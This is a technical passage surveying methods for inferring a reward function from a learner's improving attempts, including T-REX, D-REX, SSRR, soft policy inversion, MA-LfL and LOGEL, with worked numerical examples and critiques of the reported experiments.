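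Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake in the ranking, but on its fourth attempt the robot tries to walk upright for the first time and covers only 3 metres. Time order ranks this attempt above the other three. A reward of 1 per metre plus 7 for being upright gives the four attempts 2, 5, 9 and 10 points, which matches the time order in every pair. The loss can therefore go as low as it would with a correct ranking, and the observer has no sign that two of the six pairs are wrong.

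 An agent trained on this reward would get 7 points for standing up and going nowhere, more than for crawling 6 metres.

A scattered error conflicts with other comparisons, which outweigh it if enough of them are correct. Systematic errors share a feature, such as a new gait, and a flexible reward function can fit them by rewarding that feature. Plateaus mostly produce scattered errors, because luck decides which of two attempts at the same skill level turns out better. Relapses and bouts of exploration are a bigger risk, since their attempts tend to resemble one another and time order ranks all of them too high. The same problem arises when something other than progress toward the goal increases with practice.

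Scattered errors also average out only over many independent comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them with the wrong label, and found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though the fit was a little looser. Its theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. An observer with twelve attempts can't get more independent comparisons by cutting more clips, because every clip from a wrongly ordered pair of attempts gets the same wrong label. One unlucky late attempt can also put many pairs in the wrong order.

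Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compare the two kinds of error most directly, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on preferences between pairs of clips and corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels, at random or according to a feature of the clips. In one test, a small vision-language model chose between images from CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model got 45.8% of its choices wrong, but an agent trained on them still learned the task, with a return of −201. With the same proportion of random errors, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, so the learned reward was still right about the differences that mattered.

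Li and colleagues conclude that errors between similar attempts usually do less harm, but their robot results only partly support this. With 40% of the labels wrong, a two-legged walker scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were random. But in eight of the twelve combinations of three robots and four noise levels, errors on similar clips led to a lower average return than random errors did. The runs also varied a lot, and the training algorithm included a filter designed to remove random errors. T-REX has no such filter.

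Label errors did the most damage on pairs the reward model was uncertain about. On HalfCheetah, with 40% of the labels wrong, the average return was 308 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on these pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a related pattern in preference data for language models, where people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It adds that training a policy on the resulting reward amplifies the errors.

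Comparing attempts that are far apart in time can help with a relapse if the relapse is short. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) shows this on a smaller scale, with a reward based on the order of frames within a single attempt. The experimenters spliced together forward and reversed pieces of expert recordings so that the robot appeared to retrace its steps. When the reward was computed from one second of video at a time, it kept rising during the loop as if the robot were making progress. With windows of three to five seconds, it levelled off or fell. An observer of a learner would similarly need to compare attempts separated by more time than the relapse lasts, but it doesn't know in advance how long that will be.

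### Making an order by adding noise

A demonstrator may not be improving, or its improvement may be too erratic for its attempts to be ranked by time. D-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, instead produces worse attempts on purpose. It copies the demonstrator's policy, replaces a proportion η of the copy's actions with random ones, and ranks attempts with a lower η as better.

The reason to expect a reliable order is simple. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability c in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. The expected proportion of wrong actions is then

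1 − c(1 − η)

With c = 0.6, the agent chooses wrongly 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at η = 0.5, and always at η = 1. Over a long attempt, the proportion of wrong choices will be close to these expected values. The observer can also make as many attempts as it likes. For the simulated robots, Brown, Goo and Niekum used 20 noise levels with five attempts at each. They discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, for the same reason that an observer of a learner might discard pairs of attempts made close together in time.

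D-REX produced an agent that scored 973 on HalfCheetah from a single demonstration with a return of 188. On Breakout, D-REX scored 95, against 59 for the best demonstration. On Hopper, it averaged 2,072, against 1,168 for the best demonstration, but with a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL did better on Hopper, with 2,700. These results are the best of three training runs, chosen by true score.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay accept adding noise but object to using only the order of the noise levels. They point out that D-REX's loss would treat noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% the same as 0%, 50% and 100%, although an agent with 1% random actions usually performs almost as well as one with none.

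To see how performance falls with noise, they added noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results with an average R² (the proportion of the variation that a curve explains) of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the assumption behind D-REX.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's method, SSRR, first uses an adversarial form of IRL to learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It then adds varying amounts of noise to the policy, scores the noisy attempts with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward function so that the total reward for each attempt matches the curve's value at that attempt's noise level. To make the rough reward more reliable on poor behaviour, they also add noise while training it, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

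Agents trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained five reward functions and chose the one that correlated best with the true reward, which an observer who didn't know the true reward couldn't do.

SSRR changes both how it makes noisy attempts and how it learns from them, so these scores don't show which change matters. The next table separates the two changes and gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials.

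| Robot | Copied policy, D-REX | Copied policy, SSRR | Noisy-AIRL, D-REX | Noisy-AIRL, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, nearly all the gain came from better attempts. Both methods failed with attempts from the copied policy but did well with those from Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, the curve improved the results, but only with the Noisy-AIRL attempts. The criticism of D-REX's loss is therefore sound, but correcting the loss helps little if the attempts are uninformative.

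SSRR also worked on a real robot arm, which learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. About a quarter of its strokes failed.

Noise doesn't always make behaviour worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum found that in most Atari games a copied policy with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never release a new ball after losing one. They therefore set the lowest noise level at 2% instead of zero. *Imitating the Imperfect* objects more broadly that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. Assuming that it does is much safer if the starting policy is already excellent. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) relies on this when it adds graded noise to an expert agent and uses the resulting order as the correct answer in a test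 of evaluation metrics.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, later identified two further weaknesses. A random action does more harm at a critical moment, so two attempts with the same amount of noise can differ greatly in quality. Random actions also produce only some kinds of bad behaviour.

Added noise can't show that a demonstrator's habits are mistakes. Brown, Goo and Niekum reason that whatever is more common in the attempts with less noise probably raises the reward. If the demonstrator always crawls, crawling is most consistent in the attempts without noise and breaks down as the noise increases, so D-REX is likely to reward it. A learner that gives up crawling for walking provides comparisons that rank crawling below walking. Ordering the attempts by time preserves those comparisons, along with any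 errors from periods when the learner got worse.

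## What does a single step of improvement reveal?

An observer who knows just the order of a learner's attempts can infer only that later attempts are probably better. An observer who also knows how the learner turns one policy into the next can learn more from less data. Jacq and colleagues proved that, for one kind of learner, two successive policies are enough to compute the reward up to shaping.

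### A bonus for randomness

The textbook way to improve a policy is to work out the value of each action under the current policy and then always take the best one. A learner that did this would stop exploring after one update, and its new policy would reveal only its favourite action in each state. Jacq and colleagues instead assume that the learner maximises an entropy-regularised objective, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the ordinary return:

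J_soft(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here E is the average over attempts, and H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy in state s. The entropy is 0 when the learner always takes the same action, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. α is now the entropy weight, which sets the size of the bonus, rather than a learning rate.

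Suppose a learner makes a single choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the entropy weight is 0.5. Always taking the better action scores 1. Choosing at random scores 0.85, which is 0.5 from reward and 0.35 from the entropy bonus. The best policy takes the better action 88% of the time and scores 1.06. Even a fully trained learner therefore sometimes takes the worse action, but the worse that action is, the less often the learner chooses it.

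When there are several steps, the learner needs a value for each action that includes what comes afterwards. The soft action value is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. The average of −ln π(a′|s′) is the entropy in s′, so the last term is the bonus for randomness at the next step.

A soft policy improvement turns the old policy π₁ into a new policy π₂ by applying the softmax rule to the old policy's soft action values, Q₁:

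π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all actions. This update is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α, except that Q₁ is calculated as if the learner will keep following its old policy rather than play optimally from then on. Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is built on this update.

### From two policies to a reward

Taking logarithms of the update gives

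α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − α ln Z(s)

An observer who knows the new policy and the entropy weight can compute the left-hand side. It equals the action's value minus a number that is the same for every action in that state.

That number is harmless because it is a form of shaping. Jacq and colleagues show that adding f(s) − γE[f(s′)] to the reward, for any function f of the state, adds f(s) to every soft action value in s. Adding the same number to every action value in a state doesn't change the softmax policy, so a soft improvement step turns any given policy into the same new policy under either reward. An observer therefore can't tell the two rewards apart from any record of soft improvements, but both have the same optimal policy.

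The same fact lets the observer finish the calculation. If f(s) is −α ln Z(s), then α ln π₂ is the soft action value for a shaped version of the true reward, r̄, under the old policy. It must satisfy the equation for soft action values:

α ln π₂(a|s) = r̄(s,a) + γ E[ α ln π₂(a′|s′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′) ]

The action a′ comes from the old policy. The average inside the brackets is therefore −α times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π₁ to π₂ in s′, a measure of how much the policy changed there. The divergence is zero if the policy did not change and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives the result of Jacq and colleagues:

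r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′)) ]

The first term is higher for actions that the learner takes more often after the update. Using it alone would mean treating the new policy as a guide to what is good. The second term raises the reward of actions that lead to states where the policy has changed a lot. This corrects for the learner's assumption, when it chose the new policy, that it would keep behaving in the old way later on. A large change shows that the old way was poor. The observer needs the dynamics to know which states each action leads to.

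### The formula by hand

In the single-choice example, the attempt ends after one action, so the second term is zero. The new policy's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. With the correct weight of 0.5, the formula gives rewards of 0.5 ln 0.88 = −0.06 and 0.5 ln 0.12 = −1.06. Both are 1.06 below the true rewards, but the gap of 1 between them is correct.

Suppose the learner faces another choice before this one. Stopping earns 0.9 and ends the attempt. Continuing earns nothing and leads to the choice between 1 and 0. Let γ be 1, and let the learner start by choosing at random in both states. Under this old policy, continuing is worth 0.85, an average reward of 0.5 plus a bonus of 0.35. Stopping is worth slightly more, so after one soft improvement the learner stops 53% of the time. Stopping is now its more likely first move, but this is a mistake, because it could earn 1 by continuing and then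 choosing well.

The next table compares the true return of each possible attempt with the return that the observer would compute from the two policies.

| Attempt | True return | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Continue, then take the better action | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| Continue, then take the worse action | 0.00 | −1.44 | −1.22 |

With both terms, every return is 1.22 too low, so the differences between attempts are exactly right. An agent trained on this reward would usually continue, although the learner it was inferred from usually stops. With the first term alone, the agent would copy the learner's mistake. This difference comes entirely from the policy's change in the second state, where the KL divergence is 0.43.

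A ranking of these three attempts would have shown the observer their order but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The inversion gives both if the observer knows the entropy weight. If the observer guesses a weight of 1 in the single-choice example, the recovered rewards are −0.13 and −2.13, and the gap is 2 instead of 1.

A wrong guess for α is fairly harmless because α multiplies the whole formula, so the error scales every reward by the same factor. If the observer also trains its agent with the guessed weight, the bonus grows in proportion and the best policy is unchanged. If it trains the agent with the true weight of 0.5, the agent takes the better action 98% of the time instead of 88%. The scale matters more when comparing different learners' rewards. Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics affect only the second term, but can change which action looks best.

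The leftover shaping depends on the environment's dynamics, so it causes problems if they change. An observer who knows that the true reward depends only on the state can remove the shaping. To do this, Jacq and colleagues look for a state-only reward and a shaping term that add up to r̄. In a deterministic environment, this recovers the true reward up to a constant.

They checked the theory in a small deterministic grid world, with γ = 0.96 and α = 0.3. The learner started with a uniformly random policy, which scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from these two policies scored 5.68, the optimum. A state-only reward worked equally well and matched the true one up to a small constant. The observer knew both policies and everything else in the formula exactly, and assumed the correct learning rule. The result therefore confirms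 the algebra but is not evidence that the method works on learners that break these assumptions.

### When the observer sees only attempts

Most observers don't have the learner's policies, so Jacq and colleagues provide an algorithm that starts from a batch of states and actions recorded at each stage of learning.

It begins by estimating a policy for each batch, choosing the one that makes the recorded actions most likely. An extra term keeps the estimates from becoming too deterministic. (An observer with a language model's checkpoints could skip this step, because each checkpoint gives the probabilities of its outputs directly.)

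The algorithm then estimates the KL divergence between each pair of successive policies by training a network ρₖ to predict the logarithm of their probability ratio, ln(πₖ/πₖ₊₁), from the state alone. The recorded actions came from the earlier policy, so the average of this logarithm in a given state is the KL divergence.

Before fitting the reward, the algorithm makes a first guess at it by imitation, fitting a policy to the last batch and taking the logarithm of that policy's probabilities. It uses this guess because the learner's last two policies would be identical if it had finished learning, so the divergence between them would be zero and the formula would reduce to α ln π.

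Finally, the algorithm looks for one reward that explains all the updates. Update k gives a target of α ln πₖ₊₁(a|s) + αγρₖ(s′) for each recorded step. Here s′ is the state that the learner actually reached, so the algorithm does not need a model of the dynamics. The targets from different updates disagree even when every estimate is perfect, because each update adds its own shaping. The algorithm therefore fits a shared reward r and a separate function fₖ for each update, by minimising

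Σₖ Σ [ targetₖ(s,a,s′) − r(s,a) − fₖ(s) + γ fₖ(s′) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the recorded steps.

### Four kinds of learner

Jacq and colleagues tried this algorithm in the grid world on learners that used four different methods. In every case the observer assumed soft policy improvement with an entropy weight of 0.7, although the true weight was 0.3. The scores are averages over ten runs.

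| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer beat three of the four learners, which suggests that the method tolerates some error in its assumptions about how the learner learns. It did slightly worse than the Q-learning learner, which adjusts its value estimates from individual experiences and chooses actions by the softmax rule. Jacq and colleagues call this a draw, which is fair because the difference of 0.34 is small compared with the variation between runs. Still, 50,000 recorded steps did not help the observer outperform this learner. Q-learning changes a policy before fully evaluating it, so this learner departs further from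 the assumed update than the first one does.

The fourth learner is an easier test than its name suggests. It had no learning algorithm, and its policies were random interpolations between the uniform policy and the optimal one. In such a mixture, the action the optimal policy takes most often is the most common one in each state, so an observer that just copied that action would also have done well.

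None of the observers reached the optimum of 5.68. Even with soft policy iteration, where only the entropy weight was wrong, the observer finished a full point short. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wrong weight from the effect of estimating policies from samples.

### Simulated robots

In the continuous control experiments, the learner was a PPO agent. Jacq and colleagues chose separately for each robot which updates the observer would see. They then trained a new PPO agent on the recovered reward for 2 million steps. In the scores below, 0 matches the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 matches that of its last.

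| Robot | Learner's updates | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

A score of 1.54 means that the observer's agent improved on the first policy by 54% more than the learner did under observation, not that the agent was 54% better than the learner. The learners had stopped early, so scores well above 1 were possible. Jacq and colleagues compare these scores with those of two standard IRL methods, which range from 0.80 to 1.15, but those methods imitated near-optimal experts and had little room to improve. The result for Ant is less certain than the others because its variation is large.

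On Hopper, the observer's agent did worse than the learner's first policy, by about as much as the learner's last policy did better. Jacq and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the observer may have mistaken falls for rewarding states. This robot often falls over early in training, and a fall is an absorbing state, meaning that the robot can't leave it.

One possible cause is the formula's second term, which is never negative and favours actions that lead to states where the policy seems to have changed. If the observer has only a few noisy records of the learner's actions as it falls, the estimates of successive policies in those states will differ by chance, and falling will look rewarding. T-REX had the opposite pattern, with some of its best results on Hopper and its worst failure on Ant, although the two experiments used different data.

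### How much of the success is imitation?

The robot experiments relied on imitation twice. The recovered reward started as the logarithm of a policy copied from the learner's last batch, and the new agent started as a copy of the learner's last recorded behaviour. The algorithm used 3,000 training steps to initialise the reward and 1,000 to fit it to the learner's updates. Jacq and colleagues found that without the reward initialisation, the fit produced rewards that generalised badly to unfamiliar states.

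Imitation alone could account for some scores above 1. In the single-choice example, the learner takes the better action 88% of the time and earns 0.88 on average. An agent that maximises the logarithm of the learner's probabilities takes the better action every time and earns 1. It beats the learner by removing the randomness, and learns nothing from the learner's improvement. PPO's policies are also random, so some of the gain on the robots may come from removing that randomness.

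Imitation can't correct a preference that the learner still has wrong, such as stopping too early in the two-step example. Testing whether the robots' rewards did this would require training an agent on the initial reward alone, with the same cloned starting policy, and comparing the scores. Jacq and colleagues report no such test. The grid-world experiments didn't use the initialisation, so their results come from the updates. On present evidence, the inversion works in a small grid world, but its contribution on the robots is unknown.

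### Checking the reward against the next update

An observer can test a recovered reward without ever seeing the true one, by using it to predict the learner's next policy. Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, proved how much a good prediction guarantees. Suppose that the learner uses soft policy improvement, and that the logarithms of the predicted and actual probabilities differ by less than δ for every action in every state. The recovered reward is then within

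αδ(1 + γ)

of the true reward, up to shaping. With α = 0.3, γ = 0.96 and δ = 0.1, the error is below 0.06. T-REX's theoretical guarantee, by contrast, depends on quantities that an observer can't measure.

Small errors in the predicted probabilities of rare actions can make δ large. If the observer predicts a probability of 2% for an action that the learner takes 1% of the time, δ is at least 0.69 and the bound rises to 0.41. Caliskan and colleagues also give a bound based on the KL divergence, which is less sensitive to errors on rare actions. But that bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards divided by α(1 − γ). With the grid world's settings and a reward range of only 1, the factor is about 10³⁶, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

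### Several learners at once

Caliskan and colleagues developed these bounds while extending the inversion to several agents that learn at the same time. Their example is two self-driving cars from different companies on the same road. One company may prioritize speed and the other safety, and each car can see what the other does but not what it is rewarded for. Earlier methods for several agents mostly assumed an equilibrium, in which the agents have already adapted to one another. Their method, MA-LfL, instead assumes that each agent is still making soft policy improvements.

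To recover one agent's reward, the observer treats the other agents as part of the environment. While their policies stay fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the formula applies with an additional average over the others' actions. It recovers the agent's reward averaged over the others' current behaviour, again up to shaping.

All the agents update at the same moment, so an update that would have helped an agent against the others' old policies may hurt it against their new ones. Soft policy improvement therefore no longer guarantees improvement. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the inversion still works, because it depends only on how the agents update, so the observer can learn the reward whether or not the learner gets better. An observer who ranked policies by time order would get the ranking wrong whenever an update made the learner worse.

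Caliskan and colleagues tested MA-LfL with two agents in a 3 × 3 grid. Both agents wanted to reach the far corner, and each also wanted either to stay close to the other or to keep away from it. After ten rounds of updates, the correlation between recovered and true rewards averaged 0.54 when both agents wanted to keep apart and 0.44 when only one did. These correlations are moderate, though the researchers call them high. In another comparison, the estimates for the two types of reward correlated at 0.55 and 0.47 with the correct type, and at 0.40 and 0.32 with the wrong one. Leftover shaping may have lowered all these figures, since a reward can be correct up to shaping and still correlate poorly with the original. Training agents on the recovered rewards would have been a better test.

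Averaging over the other agents' behaviour also limits what the observer can infer. If nearby cars start to drive differently, a car's average reward for changing lanes changes even though its goal stays the same. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) warns that a reward which perfectly explains an agent's behaviour in one interaction may fail to predict it in another. The paper proposes that the observer choose which interactions to watch.

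### The learner's beliefs

Soft policy improvement assumes that the learner knows the true value of each action under its old policy, but a real learner has only estimates. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover those estimates. They imagine watching a friend play slot machines without seeing the payouts. If the best machine happens to have paid badly so far, the friend will avoid it, and the observer can discover only that the friend thinks it is poor.

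Their learner keeps an estimate μₐ of each machine's average payout and a measure σₐ of its uncertainty about that estimate. It plays machine a with probability

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ)

where v is a known function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reversing v gives μₐ = κ + σₐv⁻¹(qₐ). Since κ is the same for every machine, it drops out of the difference between two estimates. The uncertainty depends on how often the friend has played each machine, which the observer can count, and on the friend's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payouts, which the observer must know. With exact probabilities, the observer recovers the gaps between the friend's estimates exactly.

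Small errors in estimated probabilities matter more once the learner strongly favors one action, and this is true of the softmax rule too. With two actions and an entropy weight of 0.5, mistaking a probability of 0.50 for 0.505 changes the recovered gap by 0.01, while mistaking 0.99 for 0.995 changes it by 0.35. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the same problem with their Boltzmann learner. They estimate its reward by dividing the logarithm of each action's frequency by β, and they prove an error bound that grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

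Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the friend plays a machine other than the overall favourite and both machines have a reasonable chance of being played. In their simulations with four machines, the share of such rounds fell towards zero as the learners settled on one machine.

An observer could estimate a learner's choice probabilities more accurately by watching for longer while its policy stayed fixed, but learners usually keep changing their policies. Petriconi and colleagues consider a learner that updates only after each batch of plays, so the observer can count how often it chose each machine within a batch. For four machines and 20 batches of 1,000 plays, their formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every estimated probability is within about 0.06 of the true one. Larger batches make the estimates more accurate, but the learner then updates less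 often.

How the observer recovers the reward also depends on the learner's update rule. A learner that follows the gradient of its expected return, like the one Ramponi and colleagues study, changes its policy differently, so the observer has to solve a different equation.

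## What can be recovered when the learner follows a gradient?

A learner that follows the gradient adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. If the reward is also a weighted sum of features the observer knows, only the weights are unknown, and the observer can find them by least squares. Ramponi and colleagues built LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner) on this idea.

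### From a parameter change to a reward

A feature is a measurement of a single step, such as the distance a robot moves or the force it uses. LOGEL assumes that the reward is

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The expected return is then a weighted sum too. If ψᵢ(θ) is the expected discounted total of feature i over an attempt by a learner with policy parameters θ, then

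J(θ) = w₁ψ₁(θ) + w₂ψ₂(θ) + …

The gradient of J depends on how each feature total responds to each parameter. The Jacobian, D, is the table of these responses, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Multiplying D by the list of weights, w, gives the gradient, so the learner's update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ Dₜ w

where α is now the learning rate again. Writing Δₜ for the change θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, the observer looks for the weights that minimise

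Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜDₜw‖²

and the solution is

ŵ = (Σₜ αₜ² DₜᵀDₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ αₜ DₜᵀΔₜ)

Suppose a robot has two policy parameters and two features, distance and force. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds one metre to the expected distance, and raising the second adds one unit of force. Neither has any other effect, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. If the parameters change by (0.3, −0.1) at a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are (0.3, −0.1) / 0.1 = (3, −1), so the learner earns 3 points per metre and loses 1 per unit of force.

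An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can't separate it from the weights. If the parameters change by (0.3, −0.1), the rate could be 0.1 with weights of (3, −1), or 0.05 with weights of (6, −2). The observer can still recover the signs and the ratio of 3 to −1, which are enough to determine the best policy. But this depends on the learner using one rate for all its parameters. Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, in effect gives each parameter its own rate. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, weights of (1, −1) would produce the same change.

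### When the answer is unique

The solution is unique if the matrix Σₜ αₜ² DₜᵀDₜ has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if some combination of features has an expected total whose gradient with respect to the parameters is zero at every observed update.

This happens in the corridor if the two features are the number of ordinary steps and the arrival on square 5, with weights of −1 and 10, and γ is 1. Any policy with some chance of going right arrives exactly once, so the arrival column of the Jacobian is zero. The learner would make the same updates if arriving were worth 1,000 points, so the observer can recover only the weight on steps. The observer can't detect reward shaping either, because it shifts every policy's expected return equally and leaves the gradient unchanged. LOGEL can therefore give a unique answer only if its features can't express a shaping term.

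When the answer isn't unique, Ramponi and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights. In the corridor, this would set the arrival weight to zero. Going right would still be optimal under that reward, but the zero comes from the penalty, not from anything the learner did.

### Updates that make the learner worse

LOGEL needs the learner to move along the gradient, but the move doesn't have to improve its performance. Suppose a learner throws at a target, and its only parameter, θ, is how many metres to the right of the target it aims. The feature is the squared miss, with a true weight of −1. Ignoring random scatter, the expected squared miss is θ² and the Jacobian is 2θ. From θ = 1, a learning rate of 1.5 changes the aim by 1.5 × 2 × (−1) = −3, to θ = −2, so the learner now misses by two metres instead of one. LOGEL still recovers the correct weight, −3 / (1.5 × 2) = −1. An observer who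 assumed that later attempts were better would conclude that the learner preferred larger misses.

Ramponi and colleagues present this tolerance as an advantage over soft policy improvement when the learner is a person, and cite evidence that human learning resembles gradient methods. However, LOGEL tolerates only setbacks that come from following the gradient. Someone who gets tired, or tries a new grip on a hunch, changes in a direction that the gradient doesn't predict. Such changes may average out over many updates if they are random, but not if they share a direction. An observer who can't assume any update rule has to rely on weaker guarantees, like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

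One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ramponi and colleagues asked how often a gradient learner with a sensible learning rate gets substantially worse early in training. Another wanted a test on data from people or a realistic simulation of human learning. The published experiments use only artificial learners.

### Working from attempts alone

An observer who has only recordings of the learner's attempts must estimate the policies, the Jacobians and the learning rates. Fitting everything at once would require derivatives of very high order, so LOGEL works in stages.

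It first clones each policy from the actions recorded at that stage, as Jacq and colleagues' algorithm does. It then estimates each Jacobian with a standard policy-gradient formula, which compares the feature totals of attempts in which the learner happened to act differently. The formula doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

Finally, LOGEL alternates between weights and rates. With the rates fixed, the least-squares formula gives the weights. With the weights fixed, the best rate for each update is

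αₜ = max(ε, gₜᵀΔₜ / gₜᵀgₜ), where gₜ = Dₜw

and ε is a small positive number that stops the algorithm from explaining an update as a step downhill. In the two-feature example, starting from weights of (1, 1) gives a rate of 0.1 and then weights of (3, −1). Starting from (1, 0) gives a rate of 0.3 and weights of (1, −0.33). Both answers fit perfectly and have the same ratio.

Cloning is a weak point because different parameters can produce the same policy. For example, if a softmax policy has one parameter per action, adding 5 to all of them leaves every action's probability unchanged. Two clones' parameters can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to learning, and LOGEL would treat the difference as part of the update. The theory assumes that behaviour identifies the parameters, which one reviewer considered very unlikely for neural networks.

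### What the error depends on

The first of two error bounds covers an observer who knows the policies and learning rates but estimates the Jacobians from n attempts per policy. After m updates, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

(M/λ) · √(dq ln(2/δ) / 2n) · (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq))

Here d is the number of policy parameters, q is the number of features, and M limits the size of the Jacobians. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more certain and the bound looser. The quantity λ is small when the updates barely distinguish some features from others.

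More attempts shrink the whole bound, but more updates shrink only the first term in the last bracket. With four parameters and five features, going from 1 update to 100 lowers that bracket from 6.2 to 4.6 if λ stays the same, whereas 100 times as many attempts would divide the whole bound by ten.

The remaining error is a bias that comes from squaring the estimated Jacobian in the least-squares formula. Suppose there is one parameter and one feature, the true Jacobian is 1, the weight is 3 and the learning rate is 1, so each update is 3. The observer's estimate of the Jacobian is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but its square averages 1.25, so the recovered weight approaches 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 as the observer sees more updates. With four times as many attempts per update, the errors halve and the recovered weight approaches 2.82. The bias would disappear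 if the learner had computed its gradient from the same attempts with the same formula, because the update would then contain the same errors.

The second bound includes the error from cloning, but covers only one update, with a known learning rate and Gaussian policies. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, and is larger when the attempts cover few kinds of state. Neither bound covers the full algorithm, which involves many updates, cloned policies and unknown learning rates.

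### Results in a grid world

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the method in a grid with five regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner followed an estimated policy gradient, and the observer knew its true policy parameters. The observer saw either one update, with 5 to 50 attempts, or 2 to 10 updates with 5 attempts each. Over 20 runs, one update was enough if the observer saw many attempts, and seeing several updates made up for having few attempts per update.

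They conclude that the bias doesn't affect the recovered weights in practice. But the test may not have been able to detect it, because they normalised both sets of weights before comparing them. Normalising would hide any bias that shrinks all the weights by the same factor, as in the example above.

In a second test, the observer had to clone the policies of four learners. One used policy gradients, and the others used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered good weights for all four within about 10 to 30 updates. The algorithm of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. LOGEL's features in this grid were the five regions, so its family of possible rewards was small and contained the true one.

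### Results on robots and a simulated car

The robot tests used Hopper and Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target. The learner was a PPO agent, which doesn't follow the plain gradient. The observers watched updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy, then trained new agents on the recovered rewards for a million steps. The results are averages over ten runs.

LOGEL found a useful reward for both robots, Hopper and Reacher, although agents learned more slowly from it on Reacher. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm did better than LOGEL on Reacher, according to one reviewer, but failed on Hopper. T-REX, with the attempts ranked by time, succeeded on Hopper and failed on Reacher.

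The comparison favoured LOGEL, since the other two methods had to learn a neural network. On Hopper, LOGEL received two features, the distance moved at each step and the squared size of the action. Apart from the overall scale, it only had to find the signs of their weights and the ratio between them. One reviewer of the paper by Ramponi and colleagues thought these informative features could easily explain the difference on Hopper. Another asked for a test in which all the methods had the same features, which the published paper does not include.

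Two reviewers were also puzzled that agents trained on LOGEL's reward for Hopper did better than the learner, which trained on the true reward. A different reward can be easier to learn from, as with well-chosen reward shaping, but one of the reviewers still wondered after the rebuttal whether the difference was just noise.

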